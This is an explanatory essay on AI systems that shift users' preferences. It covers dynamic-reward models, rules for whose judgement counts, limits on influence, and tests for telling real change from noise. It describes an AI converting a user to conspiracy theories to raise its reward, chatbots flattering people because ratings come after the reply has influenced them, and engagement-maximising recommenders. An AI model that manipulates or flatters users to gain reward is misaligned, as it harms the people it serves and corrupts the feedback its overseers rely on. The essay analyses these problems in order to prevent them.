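Most methods for training AI assume a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, rewards, and the chance that each action leads to each new situation. Their version adds the person's state of mind. This determines how the person scores each outcome, and the AI's actions can change it.

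In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and scores them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores them at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him. Bob at the start and Bob at the end disagree about what the AI should have done. The mathematics doesn't settle which of them is right, and the numbers could be the same if the AI had introduced him to opera instead.

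Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a fault in each.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early wants get locked in |
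| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the path of their wants unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
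| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose wrongly |
| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option they all accept |

They argue that training recommender systems for long-term engagement resembles optimising real-time reward, while the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles optimising final reward. This would help explain why chatbots flatter people, since people rate a reply after it has influenced them.

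An AI that goes by a person's initial wishes can end up acting against what the person later wants. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

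ParetoUD, the strictest of the eight, considers all the person's possible evaluations and treats a change as legitimate only if no version of the person would rather the AI had done nothing. This prevents the AI from creating a want and then counting its satisfaction as a success. But it also lets the version of Bob who is a conspiracy theorist veto help that would keep him sensible, and a smoker who craves cigarettes could block help with quitting.

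### Limits on how far a system may change someone

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, argues that it is unrealistic to stop AI from influencing people and proposes limiting that influence instead. Its ideal system estimates a person's wellbeing from behaviour, feedback and language, and tries to improve it within five constraints. The system should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and do things the person will still endorse later. It should also limit how far and how fast it changes their preferences, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

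The limit on influence applies to the sum, over time, of the gaps between a person's preferences with the system and without it. Suppose a viewer's taste for very short videos would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale without the system, but rises to 23, 26 and 29 over three months with it. The gaps of 3, 6 and 9 add up to 18, so a limit of 15 would rule out this system. A separate cap on each step would catch a sudden jump.

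No single constraint would be enough. Alice ends up endorsing what her assistant did, so the assistant would pass the test of later endorsement. But it would fail the test of accurate beliefs if it soothed her by making her think her diet was safer than it was. Together, the constraints offer some protection against manipulation that people are later grateful for.

Designers would still have to decide most of what counts as legitimate, because they set the budgets and choose the comparison. Kanwal and Tran admit that how people would develop without any intervention is an inadequate comparison in cases such as addiction. An assistant that helped a smoker lose her taste for cigarettes would use up more of its budget than one that left her smoking. For education, they suggest the right comparison might be a human tutor.

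### Telling a change of mind from noise

A system that follows every change in people's answers will also follow random variation. Suppose someone leans toward patient A and chooses A 80 per cent of the time. Any two of their answers will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though their view never changes. So the instability that Keswani and colleagues found doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind.

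They also found a more orderly change in some people, whose fitted models came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over the sessions. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts. An AI should follow them in the first case and probably not in the second, but their choices alone don't show which case it is.

Keswani and colleagues therefore want systems to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. If a person says "I've decided that time on the waiting list matters more than I thought", the system has a reason to update that the choice alone wouldn't provide. The person then largely decides which changes are legitimate, and the system is less likely to mistake fatigue for a new moral view. This approach has some of the same weaknesses as asking people directly, since they can't always explain themselves,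 but a person who has just made a choice has something definite to explain.

### Treating a return visit as a sign of value

Some designers of recommender systems distrust clicks as a signal and give more weight to another behaviour, whether people come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest that ranks items by how likely people are to save them and return to them.

The best argument for designing AI to follow changes in human behaviour comes from *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), which uses the timing of visits to distinguish engagement from the value people get from a platform. It argues that instant gratification brings people back only for a short time, while real value has a lasting effect. If someone watches forty videos on Monday and doesn't return for a fortnight, the long session probably did little for her.

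Planning further ahead prevents a platform from rewarding content that holds people today but drives them away next week. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored this partly to avoid clickbait. But the designer has decided in advance that whatever lasts is valuable, and cravings and habits can last too. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have nowhere else to go.

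The data don't settle whether people return to a system because they are satisfied or because they are hooked. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), people came back about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones, which fits either explanation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared the mood of developers' messages to an AI coding tool with whether they kept using it. The correlation was 0.15, so mood accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in who returned.

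A return visit is therefore better evidence than a long session that something is worth having, but it is poor evidence that the thing is improving. In the model of gripping videos, the user kept coming back even as her visits lost most of their value.

### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards suited to their roles, rather than target preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. We judge doctors and teachers similarly. A patient's wishes matter a great deal, but a good doctor doesn't prescribe more opioids just because the patient has begun to ask for more.

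A good assistant, in their view, admits that it is unsure what someone values and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It lets the person's values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulation. It should be guided by people's judgement of what good assistance looks like, so a user's growing appetite for flattery wouldn't count in favour of a flattering chatbot. This protects people from a system that simply acts on whatever they have come to want.

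Someone still has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most people who judge an AI's outputs are insensitive to some form of discrimination, the AI will do harm. A standard such as "don't manipulate" also leaves the hardest question open, because people disagree about where encouragement ends and manipulation begins. But the role at least lets them argue about this in public, whereas a company can choose a recommender system's settings without telling anyone.

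### Is it paternalistic not to follow?

Under all these proposals, a system would sometimes detect a change in a person's behaviour and not adapt to it. An obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. A man who has started ordering takeaways every night presumably knows that he has, and he may be nursing a sick parent and have no time to cook. The designer knows none of this, may have something to sell, and can easily mistake their own tastes for his interests. Similarly, the pianist who came to love teaching wouldn't want an assistant that kept reminding her about performing.

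This objection is strong against a system that blocks people but much weaker against one that merely declines to speed them up. If the assistant doesn't move takeaways to the top of the screen, the man can still order one with a few extra taps. Moving them there would also influence him, so following his behaviour isn't a neutral alternative. As Kanwal and Tran argue, every design makes some actions easier than others.

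It also matters who asked for the resistance. Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, so when it refuses, it is acting on her own judgement. But she could have good reasons to change her mind, and an assistant that held her to one request for ever would be intolerable. It could let her cancel the rule with a day's notice, which would usually give a passing craving time to fade while still letting her cancel if she had really changed her mind.

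This won't be enough in some cases, such as when a person is about to lose their home through gambling. Societies already accept some interference in such cases, but disagree about how much. A company that trains an assistant has no special authority to settle that disagreement, so it should intervene more forcefully only under rules that others can inspect and challenge.

### Checks a designer could run

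Designers can avoid many of these conflicts by finding out more before they decide whether to follow a change. They could start by comparing how people changed with how they would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues call change without the AI the natural evolution of a person's rewards, and use it to define influence. A company could make this comparison by giving a new feature to a random half of its users and measuring what both halves want, do and feel some months later.

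The choice of comparison can change the conclusion, as it did for the players in the mouse game, so a designer should compare the system with a simpler version of itself as well as with no system at all. This check also detects only problems that the AI causes. The woman who neglects sleep would end up at 0.6 with or without an assistant, so the check would not detect her problem.

A company could offer breaks at random to people who already use its system, to learn whether they are better off away from it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) proposes breaks for a different purpose, to sustain engagement. The effects may be small. A company would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, the size found in the Facebook trial. A large platform could easily run a trial of that size, but an assistant that studies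 one user could not.

Breaks also have to last until any withdrawal has passed, or they will make every habit look valuable. Where people use a platform because their friends do, whole schools or groups of friends should take the break together. The results can still need interpretation. Kanwal and Tran cite a trial in which people who left Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and felt better. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much following the news matters.

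An informed trial of the alternatives can reveal a bias that the person would have even without AI. The assistant could help the woman keep regular hours for three weeks, show her how she slept and felt, and then ask which routine she wants. She may never have experienced the better option long enough to judge it, like the walkers who found a gait that used less energy only after someone led them through it.

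The assistant should ask her which routine she prefers at the end of the three weeks, while both are fresh in her mind. Waiting to see what she does is not enough, because in the biased model she would drift back to 0.6 even if she preferred 1.0. If she chooses the early nights and then drifts away from them, she may want help keeping to them. If she chooses the late nights after a fair trial, the assistant should accept that unless it has good evidence that she has misunderstood something.

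Asking people to judge a choice later guards against relying on choices that only felt right at the time. A week after helping someone write a message, a chatbot could ask whether it was a good idea, since by then they know how the other person took it. The chatbot could also use a method from the kidney study and ask the same question twice in one session. If someone's answers differ 20 per cent of the time within a session and 22 per cent a month apart, probably very little has changed over the month. If the second figure is 50 per cent, something has changed, and the chatbot can ask the person what it was.

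A later judgement can't be the only test, because the system may have shaped it. Before Alice's assistant begins, it could ask her what would count as failure and record her answer. If she later says she is happy, it can show her that answer, along with her latest blood test, and ask her again.
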